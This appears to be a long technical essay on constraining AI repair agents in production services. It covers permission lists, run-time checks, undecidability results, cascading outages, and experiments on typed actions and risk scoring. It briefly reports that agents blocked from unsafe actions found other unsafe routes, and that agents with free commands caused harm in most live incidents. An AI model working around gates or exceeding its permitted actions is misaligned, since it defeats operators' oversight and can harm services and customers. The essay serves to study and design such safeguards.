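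Doshi and colleagues would instead write rules about sequences and about where data may go. A rule can block a sequence, require one, allow one without asking, or call for the user's confirmation. They tried the idea in Alloy, a program that searches all possible runs of a small model up to a fixed length. Alloy soon found runs that leaked private data when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent in the model could still reschedule meetings. The researchers had tested only a model and had not yet built software to enforce such rules on a working agent.

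*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that Google researchers built for rules about sequences of tool calls. In one example, an agent has to refund whoever sent the user money last week. An allowlist would have to include the tool that lists transactions and the tool that sends money, and would then permit any payment to any account. A Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow only a payment whose recipient and amount appear in the result.

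The shop could use the same approach to refuse a second restart of checkout until the first replica is ready. The rule would need the agent's command history and one readiness signal, but no load figure. It would prevent the failure described above if nothing but the agent restarted replicas, but the agent's history would not show that an engineer or a software deployment had taken the first replica down.

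### Unsafe control actions and their contexts

The hazard analysis method STPA gives builders a systematic way to find these conditions. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* writes each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context can include the system's condition, its surroundings, earlier actions and parameter values, but a fixed list can use only the parameter values.

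Engineers then turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. For the shop's agent, the handbook's four types might lead to the constraints below. The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, so its example is draining traffic.

| Type | Constraint on the agent | What a rule must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting | Restart payment within two minutes if it hangs | Whether payment is responding |
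| Acting | Do not restart a checkout replica when the others cannot carry its traffic | Load and spare capacity |
| Wrong time or order | Do not restart a second replica until the first is ready | Repairs in progress |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Keep traffic away from a site until the site has recovered, then restore it | The site's condition |

No entry in the last column appears in the command. The handbook calls the four types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action belongs to one of them, but a team can still miss some contexts.

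The handbook also tells analysts to describe the true state of the system in each context, not the controller's belief about it. The constraint on checkout applies when the other replicas cannot carry the traffic, whether or not the monitoring shows this. Analysts consider wrong, late or missing measurements at the last step, as possible causes. An engineer who has written a good run-time check for load therefore still has to consider how the load figure could be wrong, late or missing.

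In STPA, failing to act is a hazard in its own right, whereas refusal had a value of 0 in the calculation. The two are consistent if B includes the loss that a repair averts, but an average can hide how uneven those losses are. Suppose that 10 of the 950 good restarts rescue a hung payment service and are worth 100 each, while the others are still worth 1. Always allowing restarts now yields 940 + 1,000 − 1,500 = 440, even though the same 50 restarts still do harm, so the best fixed rule changes from refusing every restart to allowing every one. A check with the same error rates as before would yield about 1,600 if it were no more likely to stop a rescue than any other good restart.

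A gate cannot by itself prevent a failure to act. Ray proves this for a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks the payment, the agent might have confirmed it. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien has the same limit, since it can stop unauthorised calls but cannot stop an agent from giving up on its task. The shop has this difficulty with a rule that the agent must eventually restore any traffic it drains, so it would need another mechanism, such as a timer that restores the traffic or an alarm that wakes an engineer.

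### What the undecidability results prove

Some researchers make the stronger claim, based on undecidability, that mathematics rules out any reliable use of fixed permissions. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop.

The oldest such result about permissions is in *Protection in Operating Systems*, by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976). They model permissions as a table with a row for each user or process, a column for each object, such as a file, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands test for certain rights and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. Harrison and colleagues call a starting table safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it.

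They prove that no algorithm can decide this for every system. The proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Each row stands for one cell of the machine's tape, and the rights record the symbols on the tape. A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

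In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the original paper, one in a proof about a restricted class of systems and one in an argument linking two versions of the question. They repaired both and confirmed that the general question is undecidable. They also doubted that the formal definition of safety was the one Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had intended, and showed that safety is also undecidable under several more natural definitions.

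The result doesn't apply to the shop's list because the proof relies on commands that can create new rows without limit, to match the machine's endless tape. Harrison and colleagues show that without such commands the question is decidable, although the worst cases probably take exponential time. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), a study of a newer permission system, also stresses how much the difficulty depends on how the question is posed.

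The other reason is that Harrison and colleagues use "safe" differently, to mean that permissions cannot spread. An agent with a fixed list keeps the same permissions unless a listed operation changes them. The shop's builders should therefore look at configuration rollback, which might restore older, broader access settings. If they keep access settings out of the files the agent can roll back, permissions cannot spread. The shop is then safe in the 1976 sense, even though its agent can still restart checkout at the peak of the sale.

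In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) present a theorem under the heading "Failure of Static Permission Sets". It states that no verifier can decide, for an arbitrary agent, whether the agent will ever violate a fixed set of permissions. They imagine an agent told to simulate a program and to delete the system's root directory if and only if the program halts. A verifier that could always tell whether this agent would attempt the deletion would solve the halting problem.

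The theorem is about predicting what an agent will attempt. It does not show that a fixed list fails to stop the attempt. If the simulated program halts and the agent asks to delete the root directory, the software refuses because that operation isn't on the list, and no prediction is needed. The list therefore works in the case that the proof constructs, provided the agent has no way around it.

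Shi and colleagues add that checks on context also fail, because a harmless-looking step may set up a harmful one and nobody can predict the whole sequence. But often a check can work without that prediction. For example, a check that counts repairs in progress can approve the first restart of checkout and refuse the second. This works only if the system is in an acceptable state when the check refuses. If a rollback has two parts and the first leaves checkout and payment with incompatible settings, refusing the second would keep the shop broken, so the check has to evaluate both parts before the first begins.

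Pérez-Acle (2026) gives a more careful result in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, about a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it may run. For a rule such as "never open the safe", an observer can catch every violation by watching the program run, but no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can approve every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody can currently certify the program as safe.

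This would matter to the shop if its agent wrote whole scripts and the builders wanted to prove each one safe beforehand. Even then, Pérez-Acle says that the theorem does not show that deployed agents fail. A time limit on the program makes every such question decidable, though checking some programs takes nearly the whole limit. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty seldom arises except in programs designed to cause it. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), which applies a related theorem to AI governance, concedes that control may be decidable for agents confined to a sufficiently simple language, and six operations with declared arguments are a very simple language.

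Pérez-Acle also says a gatekeeper can still aim for a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It may reject anything in between. A list of operation names cannot achieve this for restarts, because "restart" covers both the invocation that rescues payment and the one that overloads checkout. A fixed list is trivial to check but lacks the information to tell these apart, whereas his gatekeeper has all the relevant information and lacks only the means to compute the answer.

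Undecidability is not the obstacle for the shop's own safety question, which is finite and fairly small. Suppose a model of the shop records how many of each service's four replicas are running and whether traffic is low, normal or high, with scaling capped at four. It has 5⁶ × 3 = 46,875 states. With 24 possible actions in each, there are about 1.1 million cases, which a computer can easily check. The search would show that the plain list permits harm, since it lets the agent restart one checkout replica after another at high traffic. Builders could add a guard rule that keeps enough replicas running and repeat the search. The answer would be only as good as the model, which leaves out retries and changing dependencies.

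### The price of leaving out every doubtful operation

A fixed list can still prevent these harms if it is short enough. If restarts sometimes do harm, the builders can remove them, along with scaling, draining and rolling back. The agent then only reads logs and metrics while engineers make the repairs, so it cannot overload checkout by restarting it. Similarly, Ray notes that one statistical method for guaranteeing a low rate of missed violations can meet its guarantee by blocking every action.

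Excluding a command also prevents the repairs the agent would have made with it. In the main example, removing restarts from the list prevents 50 harmful restarts and 950 good ones. This is better than allowing all restarts, but its net benefit is 705 lower than that of the run-time check. Exclusion becomes better than the check only when a harmful restart does more than 171 times as much harm as a good one does good.

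Those figures assume that nobody makes a repair the agent has refused. In practice the agent can escalate to an engineer. Suppose the engineer recognises every harmful restart and carries out only the good ones. The table shows the results if the delay leaves a good restart with 80 per cent of its value during the day and 20 per cent at night.

| Rule | Daytime value | Night-time value | Calls to an engineer |
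|---|---|---|---|
| Leave restarts off the list and escalate them all | 760 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Run-time check, escalating what it stops | 781 | 724 | 140 |

During the day the two rules are almost equal, so a team might reasonably prefer the simpler one. But the comparison leaves out the engineers' time, and they are called about seven times as often with the short list. Tired or hurried engineers would also miss some of the harmful restarts.

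Removing an operation may also change what the agent does next. An agent that cannot restart checkout may scale it to zero and back instead, which raises the proportion of scaling commands that are harmful. More generally, Ray notes that error rates measured while nobody blocks an agent need not hold once a gate starts blocking it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of safety methods, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report results from a benchmark of agents that carry out transactions. Blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding rests on a single study. If the shop's builders remove restart, they should therefore recalculate p for scaling, draining and rolling back before deciding whether to keep those operations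 on the list.

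## Outage records and production traces: how a restart spreads a failure

A harmful restart can cause far more requests to fail than the one replica would have served, because other services react to its loss. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large services, defines a cascading failure as one that "grows over time as a result of positive feedback". In the chapter's example, one replica fails under overload and the others take on its requests, which makes them more likely to fail too. A restart also removes a replica, though usually for less time than a crash. Draining a replica and scaling a service down remove capacity too, so three of the four operations that the shop's agent can use to make changes can start a cascading failure.

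### How failures build up during a restart

Suppose the shop now runs checkout on ten replicas, and each can serve 100 requests a second. Total capacity is 1,000 requests a second, or 900 while one replica restarts. At a load of 800, the other nine replicas can handle all the traffic, so no request fails.

At a load of 950 requests per second, 50 fail in the first second. The callers retry those 50 one second later, when 950 new requests also arrive, so 100 of the 1,000 requests fail.

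| Second | New requests | Retries | Served | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 0 | 900 | 50 |
| 2 | 950 | 50 | 900 | 100 |
| 3 | 950 | 100 | 900 | 150 |

If the restart takes 30 seconds, 1,500 requests a second are failing by the end of it. Once the replica is back at full capacity, checkout can serve 50 more requests a second than the number of new ones customers send. The number of failures per second therefore falls by 50 every second and reaches zero after another 30 seconds, a minute after the restart began.

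But a restarted replica often handles fewer requests at first, because it has lost its cache, the store of recent answers it keeps in memory. Until the cache refills, the replica has to fetch those answers from a slower database. If it returns at half capacity, checkout can serve 950 requests a second, exactly as many as arrive, so the backlog of 1,500 never clears. All ten replicas are running, but each attempt to check out has only a 39 per cent chance of success.

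The cache usually fills up and the backlog then drains, but an overload can prevent this. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, reproduced the problem with a small web application that checked a cache first and queried a database for anything missing. When they deleted the most popular items from the cache, the application sent the database so many requests that they timed out, which left the application with nothing to put back in the cache. At low request rates the application recovered even after they wiped the whole cache, but at higher rates losing part of it kept the application failing for the full hour of the test.

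The size of the risk depends on what share of requests the cache normally answers. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 per cent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache is empty at that load, all 3,000 requests reach the database, ten times what it can handle.

O'Reilly's edition of *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a similar chain with one more step. The overloaded backend runs out of processor time and begins to fail its health checks, the regular tests that show whether a replica is working. Platforms commonly restart or remove replicas that fail these tests, which reduces capacity further. The chapter warns that engineers are unlikely to work out the full chain during an outage, especially if different teams own the two ends. A repair agent could also miss the connection and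 restart the slow backend when the fault is in the cache.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

The arithmetic so far treats a failed request as free. Real replicas spend some effort on a request even if they end up rejecting it. Suppose that rejecting 50 requests takes as much capacity as serving one, so a rejection costs c = 0.02 of a served request. With all ten replicas back at full strength, checkout has 50 requests a second to spare at a load of 950. That spare capacity can pay for

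(C − L) / c = (1,000 − 950) / 0.02 = 2,500

rejections a second, where C is capacity and L is the load of new requests. If fewer than 2,500 requests a second are failing when the replica returns, the backlog shrinks. If more are failing, rejections use up capacity that checkout needs for new requests, and the backlog grows.

About 35 seconds into the restart, failures pass 2,500 a second. If the restart takes 30 seconds, checkout therefore recovers by itself in roughly a minute and a half. A 40-second restart leaves checkout overloaded for as long as customers keep trying, even though nothing is broken any more.

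This is a metastable failure, one that keeps itself going after its cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Their examples come from years of operating large systems, and Huang and colleagues describe them as simplified versions of failures at Facebook. In this framework, a system is stable if it recovers from any temporary overload, and vulnerable if it works normally but an overload could tip it into lasting failure. The trigger is the event that causes the overload, and the sustaining effect is the feedback, such as retries, that keeps it going. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since problems of this kind were already known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

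Huang and colleagues turned the framework into conditions that builders can calculate. A trigger that removes capacity m can overload the system only if

m ≥ C − L

Restarting one checkout replica removes 100. At a load of 800 there are 200 to spare, so the restart cannot cause an overload by itself. At 950 there are only 50. The condition for surviving every trigger is much stricter:

L < C / (w_L × w_C)

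Here w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If callers retry at most twice, each request can arrive three times, so w_L is 3. If we ignore any loss of capacity, checkout is stable only below 333 requests a second. At 800 requests a second it can safely lose one replica, but losing three might start a failure that continues after they return.

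Most operators knowingly run above the stable limit because, as Huang and colleagues say, it is much more efficient. Charapko (2024) adds in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible to avoid. Charapko's slides give an example close to the shop's, in which a system with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second is already vulnerable at its normal load of 750. A rule against restarting a vulnerable system would therefore block nearly all restarts.

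A small difference can also separate a brief disturbance from a lasting failure. Huang and colleagues ran a database on three servers, sent it a steady stream of requests, and temporarily took processor time away from the main server. Clients waited three seconds for an answer, then retried up to four times.

| Processor time removed | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
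| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients were soon attempting around 20,000 requests a second, of which about 600 succeeded. The researchers watched for 500 seconds and saw no recovery.

They slowed a server instead of restarting it, and they tested only one database, so the exact figures don't carry over to the shop. Still, one extra second made the difference, and an agent can hardly predict the length of a restart that accurately, which is a problem for anybody writing a run-time check. In the last row, cutting the load by about a third gave the system enough room to recover, which suggests that a check could require a generous margin without locating the boundary exactly.

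Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, propose that engineers find the dangerous region in advance by combining queueing models, simulations and emulated services. They use several kinds of model because there are too many combinations of settings and run-time behaviour to test directly. The shop's builders could use this method to decide what margin to require, though they would need to update the model as checkout changed.

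### Restarts as cause and as cure

Bronson and colleagues said that metastable failures were common but gave no figures, so Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for cases. They found 21, including four each at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained 11 of the 21. Engineers' errors, such as faulty settings or code, triggered about 45 per cent, and load spikes triggered about 35 per cent; some incidents had both triggers. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade.

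Only one of the 21 outage records lists a restart as its trigger. In July 2017, operators were restarting the servers of an Apache Cassandra database one after another for maintenance. Each restart put more load on the remaining servers, which then also had to help the restarted server catch up on the data it had missed. The operators got the servers to rejoin only by turning off a feature.

By contrast, restarts or reboots were part of the repair in five of the 21 incidents. Adding capacity also helped in five incidents, but a planned scale-up at Amazon Web Services in December 2021 overloaded a network and set off a nine-hour outage. Connections timed out, clients retried, and the retries caused more timeouts. Reversing the scale-up would not by itself have stopped the retries, even though "scale" looks like the mildest of the shop agent's changes because the agent can reverse it.

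The Twitter case shows that a restart can be the right response even when the system is overloaded. During a test at peak load on a busy day, requests queued up in one of the company's core services. The longer queue gave the program more memory to clean up, which slowed its work and made the queue grow further. Operators cut the load three times, but even at the pre-test load, the service stayed below its target until they restarted it.

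A guard rule that blocked every restart under overload would have blocked this repair. The shop's check therefore needs to distinguish two situations that may look alike on a graph of failed requests. In the first, nine busy replicas are handling the load and a restart would overload them. In the second, a backlog is already keeping checkout down, and clearing it may be the quickest way to restore service. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that incident reports repeatedly describe drastic steps, such as restarting the system or cutting off communication, as the only ones that stopped a failure in progress.

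These counts are not enough to estimate p, the share of proposed restarts that do harm, because companies publish reports about outages and not about routine restarts that work. A single harmful case among 21 could appear whether one restart in a thousand does harm or one in ten million. The five successful repairs also don't show that restarting is usually a good response, because the reports leave out most of the restarts that engineers tried without effect and all of those they rightly decided against.

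The search method also affects the counts. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of a metastable failure, including retries and the deliberate dropping of requests, which helps explain why both are frequent in their sample. They also used judgement where a report lacked detail, and they mark some cases as only plausible. The reports are good evidence of how a routine operation can spread a failure. But to estimate p, the shop would need a log of all its restarts, including harmless ones, with the load, the repairs in progress and the result for each.

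### Two outages in 2025

Operators' reports from 2025 show that the load measured before a restart can be a poor predictor of the load after it. On 12 September, Cloudflare released a version of its customer dashboard with a bug that made it call an internal program, the Tenant Service, far more often than necessary (Cloudflare, 2025). Other Cloudflare services use the Tenant Service to check whether a request has permission. Engineers deployed a new version of the Tenant Service at 17:50 UTC, and seven minutes later it could no longer handle the requests.

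When the Tenant Service restarted, all users' dashboards tried to re-authenticate at once, a pattern known as a thundering herd, and the service became unstable again. Cloudflare says the pattern is common but the dashboard bug amplified it, so the restart was only partly to blame.

Running more copies of the Tenant Service raised the availability of Cloudflare's API to 98 per cent by 18:17, but the dashboard did not recover. At 18:58 engineers released a change that they had good reason to think would remove the remaining errors, but it brought the API down again. They reversed it at 19:12, which ended the outage after an hour and a quarter. An agent with the shop's list could have run the extra copies but could not have released the 18:58 change, because releasing new code isn't on the list.

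A run-time check on load would have struggled to identify the restart as unsafe, because the surge of requests began only when the service came back and no earlier reading would have included it. Cloudflare also had trouble telling retries from new requests in its measurements. The company has since given the service much more capacity, and it planned to add random delays to the dashboard's retries and mark each request as new or repeated.

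The second case is Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025, in a program called Service Control. Google had added new quota checks to the program two weeks earlier and released them region by region without trouble. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the faulty code never ran during that release because only a particular policy change would trigger it. The change came on 12 June.

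In larger regions, the restarts then overloaded a database table, because all of Service Control's tasks accessed it as they started again. According to the part of Google's report that Ventrata reproduced on its status page, the program lacked randomised exponential backoff, a method in which each caller waits longer after every failure, with some random variation so that callers don't all return together. Engineers slowed task creation and sent some traffic to other databases. Full recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes in one region.

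Service Control had to restart, so leaving "restart" off the list of allowed commands would not have helped. The harm came from the number of restarts in a short time, which limits on individual commands do not control. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a control layer at Google that addresses this. When an agent asks to drain a cell, the layer checks that enough capacity is available and limits the overall rate of such actions, whether agents or people request them.

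On 18 November, two months after its dashboard failed, Cloudflare had a larger outage when a bad data file spread to its core proxy, the program that handles customers' web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). To fix it, engineers stopped the file from spreading, replaced it with a known good version, and then forced the proxy to restart. The order was probably essential, since the same restart command could have loaded the bad file again if engineers had run it before replacing the file.

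### How many services one restart can reach

The checkout example follows one service, but a restart also affects the services that call it. Bindschaedler's blast-radius figures for Alibaba, a median of 8 services and a maximum of 177, come from traces, which record the path of each request through a system. Alibaba published the traces in 2021, and he processed two million rows covering 5,459 services and 11,690 links between them. The most connected service had 74 callers and called 113 others.

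These numbers describe dependencies between services. The traces record calls rather than restarts, so a blast radius of 8 means that a restart could disturb eight services, and some of those may keep working without any customer noticing a problem. Incomplete traces can also understate the blast radius because they miss some dependencies. Bindschaedler reports that if a company records half of its requests, only 46 per cent of the links are visible.

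A service that calls no others can still have many callers, and none of them can get a response from it while it restarts. An agent might misread the direction of the links and take such a service for a safe target, because no other service needs to restart with it. When Bindschaedler simulated faults in Alibaba's system, 79 per cent of them hit services that call no others. In the shop, payment might be such a service.

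The large gap between the median and the maximum might seem to favour a list with separate entries for each service. The builders could permit restarts of services with few callers and leave the hubs to engineers. This works on the day of release, but the dependencies change afterwards for several reasons:

- A feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off while it runs, can start a new chain of calls.
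- In an A/B test, some customers use a version of the shop that calls different services.
- A gradual release leaves two versions running side by side, with different dependencies.
- Operators move traffic between sites, so a quiet service can become a busy one.

Suppose the builders allow the agent to restart the stock service because only checkout calls it. Two weeks later, the marketing team turns on an "in stock today" label beside each search result, so search now calls stock for every item it displays. The entry on the list hasn't changed, but stock now handles many times more load, and restarting it can stall search as well as checkout.

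Engineers may not know about such a link until it fails. Huang and colleagues cite a Spotify outage in June 2013 that lasted more than eight hours. It began when an unexpected dependency between services caused a load spike. Bindschaedler's case against fixed restart boundaries is therefore strong for large systems like Alibaba's, but weaker for small ones. Meta's traces, which he also examined, had only 511 links among 392 services. A company with six services could review its dependencies whenever someone turned on a flag.

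### Software built to restart safely

An older line of research studies how to build software so that restarting it is routine. In 2003, George Candea and Armando Fox proposed crash-only software, which can be stopped only by crashing it and started only by running its recovery code. Because that code runs at every start, engineers find its faults early instead of during an emergency.

Candea, Fox and three colleagues followed this in 2004 with microreboot. According to Bindschaedler, they showed that many failures are transient and that restarting the smallest recoverable part of a program can fix them faster than restarting the whole program. Parts that depend on each other form a recovery group and restart together. The original system read these groups from configuration files that engineers wrote when they deployed the application. The groups were therefore set in advance, like a fixed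 list of allowed commands, and this worked because the dependencies in the files stayed accurate while the program ran.

This research supports a fair objection to treating restarts as dangerous in general. If a team builds its services this way, p may be low enough that always allowing restarts is the better fixed rule. Bindschaedler identifies two assumptions behind the method, and the 2025 outages suggest two more.

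| Condition | What goes wrong in the shop without it |
|---|---|
| The boundaries of each recovery group are known and stay the same | The agent restarts stock and stalls search |
| A restart does not destroy or invalidate the application's data | Customers lose carts that a replica kept only in memory |
| Callers spread out their retries and can safely repeat a request | All callers return at once, or a customer pays twice |
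| The remaining replicas can carry the load | Requests fail and retries build up |

Builders can establish and test the second and third conditions before release. Farahbakhsh and colleagues give evidence that this can remove a metastable failure altogether. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step under a normal load of 30, with clients that retried every four steps. The server recovered from a small surge in load, but after a larger one its backlog grew without limit, partly because it was spending capacity on retries of requests it had already answered. The problem disappeared when clients waited longer after each failed attempt. Keeping new requests in a separate queue and serving them first worked better, because it removed the problem without the extra waiting.

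They also criticise the earlier studies for describing symptoms, such as high load and slow responses, without explaining the cause. In their account, each component acts to restore its own normal state, which disturbs the others and causes them to do the same. A repair agent that restarts one service and pushes load onto its neighbours fits this description. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied a failure at a large gaming company in a cluster manager, a program that keeps the right number of servers running. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down. A guard rule that checks only load might miss this kind of failure, because it did not involve the usual lasting overload.

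The first and last conditions in the table can change after release, however well the builders have designed each service. The builders can add spare capacity to guard against high load. With an eleventh replica, checkout could still handle 1,000 requests a second during a restart, which is enough for a load of 950. Starting a replacement before stopping the old replica has much the same effect. Protecting against every trigger takes far more capacity. With at most two retries per request, checkout would need 29 replicas to stay in the stable region at that load.

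For most companies, the eleventh replica and better retry rules would be worth the money, and they would make it easier to justify including "restart" on a fixed list. But the spare capacity covers only one missing replica. A repair agent restarts things after something has already gone wrong, when another replica may well be down.

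## Controlled experiments on repair agents

Researchers can measure how often an agent's repairs do harm by breaking services on purpose in a test system, letting the agent attempt the repair, and recording every result. Outage reports cannot show this. Three experiments from 2026 compared agents with different amounts of freedom. A system from 2025 lets the agent try a repair and undoes it if things get worse.

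### Typed actions against free commands

Bindschaedler gave one agent full access to the command line and limited others to his seven typed actions. Each action has an effect type, which determines what the executing program does if a plan fails halfway. GPT-4 diagnosed each fault and planned the repair, and in one version another agent reviewed the plan.

| Effect type | How the program recovers | Actions |
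|---|---|---|
| Restartable | It runs the action again | Restart |
| Reversible | It applies an exact inverse automatically | Restore traffic, scale, cut off an unstable dependency, limit the rate of requests |
| Compensatable | It runs a compensating step that the plan must include | Drain traffic, roll back configuration |
| Irreversible | It cannot recover, so it blocks the action unless an engineer authorises it | None of the seven |

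The system also limits which services a plan may touch. An algorithm without a language model uses recent traces to compute a restart group, the set of services that may have to restart together. The group includes the failing service and every service it calls, directly or indirectly. Services that call each other in a loop count as one unit, and called services restart before their callers.

When the shop's checkout fails, the group is therefore checkout, payment and stock, with checkout last. If the agent proposes to restart search, the program rejects the plan and returns the reason, and the agent can then revise the plan. Other rules cap a group at 30 services, limit parallel restarts to five, and require the agent to drain traffic from any service with more than 20 callers before restarting it.

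The live tests used a social network with ten services and a hotel booking site with eight, both from DeathStarBench, an open-source collection of test systems. The tool Chaos Mesh injected faults, such as crashed replicas, while the applications received about 30 requests a second. Bindschaedler also simulated 100 incidents for each version of the agent on service graphs derived from the Alibaba traces.

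A repair counted as harmful if, for more than 30 seconds, it made latency or the error rate more than 10 per cent worse than in the minute before the agent first acted. The first five seconds after an action did not count. Figures in brackets below are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| What the agent had | Simulation | Social network | Hotel booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free commands | 77% | 90% (74–98%), 30 incidents | Not tested |
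| Typed actions | 24% | 0% (0–12%), 30 incidents | Not tested |
| Typed actions and a reviewing agent | 4% | 0% (0–7%), 50 incidents | 0% (0–31%), 10 incidents |

The difference in the live runs is far too large to be chance. Across all his live runs, including those that varied the faults and random seeds, the typed agents did no harm in 295 incidents. If we treat these incidents as one sample, the true rate of harm is below about 1.2 per cent. That would be low enough to allow the actions unchecked even if a harmful action did 30 times as much harm as a good one did good, since the limit in that case was 3.2 per cent. But all 295 incidents took place in small applications under light load, so they are weak evidence about a restart at peak traffic.

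The experiment also tested more than a fixed list. The typed agents had to stay within the restart group, and the executing program limited the rate of repairs and checked for conflicts with other plans. These rules depend on the target or the state. Bindschaedler did not test the seven actions without them, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop from 90 per cent to zero came from limiting the agents to seven actions.

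He reports that raising or lowering the numerical thresholds by half did not change the harm rates, and he attributes this to the typed actions. In the live tests, however, two of the thresholds could not have affected the results. A service in a ten-service application has at most nine callers, so the draining rule never applied, even with its threshold halved. No group could reach the cap either.

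None of the checks he lists compares the load with the spare capacity. A plan can state its own preconditions, so the planning agent could add one about load, and the reviewing agent might notice if it was missing. If neither did so, restarting a checkout replica on the evening of the sale would count as a permitted action on a permitted target.

The simulation is less persuasive than the live tests. Bindschaedler calibrated the simulation's model of harm to the agents' behaviour and assumed the worst about how failures spread. He says this is why simulated harm exceeds live harm. That explanation fits the results for the typed agents, but the agent with free commands did more harm live than in simulation.

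The agent was also slower at restarting most failed services, taking about 23 seconds, including 13 for the language model, whereas Kubernetes restarted them by itself in about 10. For services that receive traffic from outside, the agent took 73 seconds and Kubernetes 75. When the platform already restarts failed services, letting an agent do it can therefore have almost no benefit, or a negative one.

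### Scoring the risk of each action

A repair involves two decisions: which action to consider and whether to carry it out. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for the second decision. The system can carry out one of twelve repair actions, escalate to an engineer, wait for more evidence, or do nothing. A policy learned from records of earlier incidents, rather than a language model, makes the choice.

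For an action a in state s, the system calculates a risk vector with three parts:

r(s, a) = (b, 1 − ρ, u)

- b is the blast radius, estimated as the share of all services that the action will disturb.
- ρ is the estimated probability of rolling the action back successfully within a time limit, so 1 − ρ measures irreversibility.
- u is uncertainty, measured by how far five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome.

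Each part has its own limit, which depends on the state, and the system rejects any action that exceeds one of them. Dai and colleagues keep the parts separate because a single score can hide a serious risk. In their example, restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70 per cent chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has 0.10 and 0.98.

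One test case resembles the shop's. A network fault cut off a payment service. The runbook action was to restart it, which risked corrupting payments in progress and disturbing six other services. The restart's risk vector was (0.52, 0.59, 0.38). The second value, irreversibility, exceeded the limit of 0.55, so the system rejected the restart and drained the service's connections instead. The incident lasted 52 seconds.

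The policy's training is a constrained decision problem, in which the system maximises reward while keeping false repairs within a budget:

maximise E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

The reward R is 1 for a resolved incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and negative for a failure. The cost c is 1 when the system carries out an action that fails or makes the incident worse. The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and ε is the budget for false repairs. During training, the penalty on false repairs grows while they exceed this budget. When the system is in use, it screens individual actions with the risk vector.

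Dai and colleagues tested this on Train Ticket, a railway booking application with 41 services. They injected 11 kinds of fault and collected 8,320 decisions from 1,664 incidents. Each action ran in an isolated copy of the application, which they reset afterwards. The policy learned from the records of a simulated operator that sometimes chose badly, not from any company's incident history.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Decisions escalated |
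|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Full method without the risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| Full method with one combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The runbook always takes the action listed for the diagnosed fault type, so it is stricter than a fixed list from which the agent chooses. False repairs here include actions that fail as well as actions that do harm. Resolved incidents include those an engineer resolved after an escalation.

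Much of the gain over the runbook may come from those engineers. Dai and colleagues do not say whether the false-repair rate is a share of all decisions or only of the actions carried out. Their formal constraint sums false repairs over all decisions, and an escalation cannot count as a false repair. If the reported rate is calculated the same way, at least 17.6 per cent of the actions that the full method carried out were false repairs (11.2 out of 63.5), which is hardly better than the runbook. Escalating a random 36.5 per cent of the runbook's decisions would then have cut its rate to 11.6 per cent. If the rate covers only actions carried out, the whole improvement comes from better choices.

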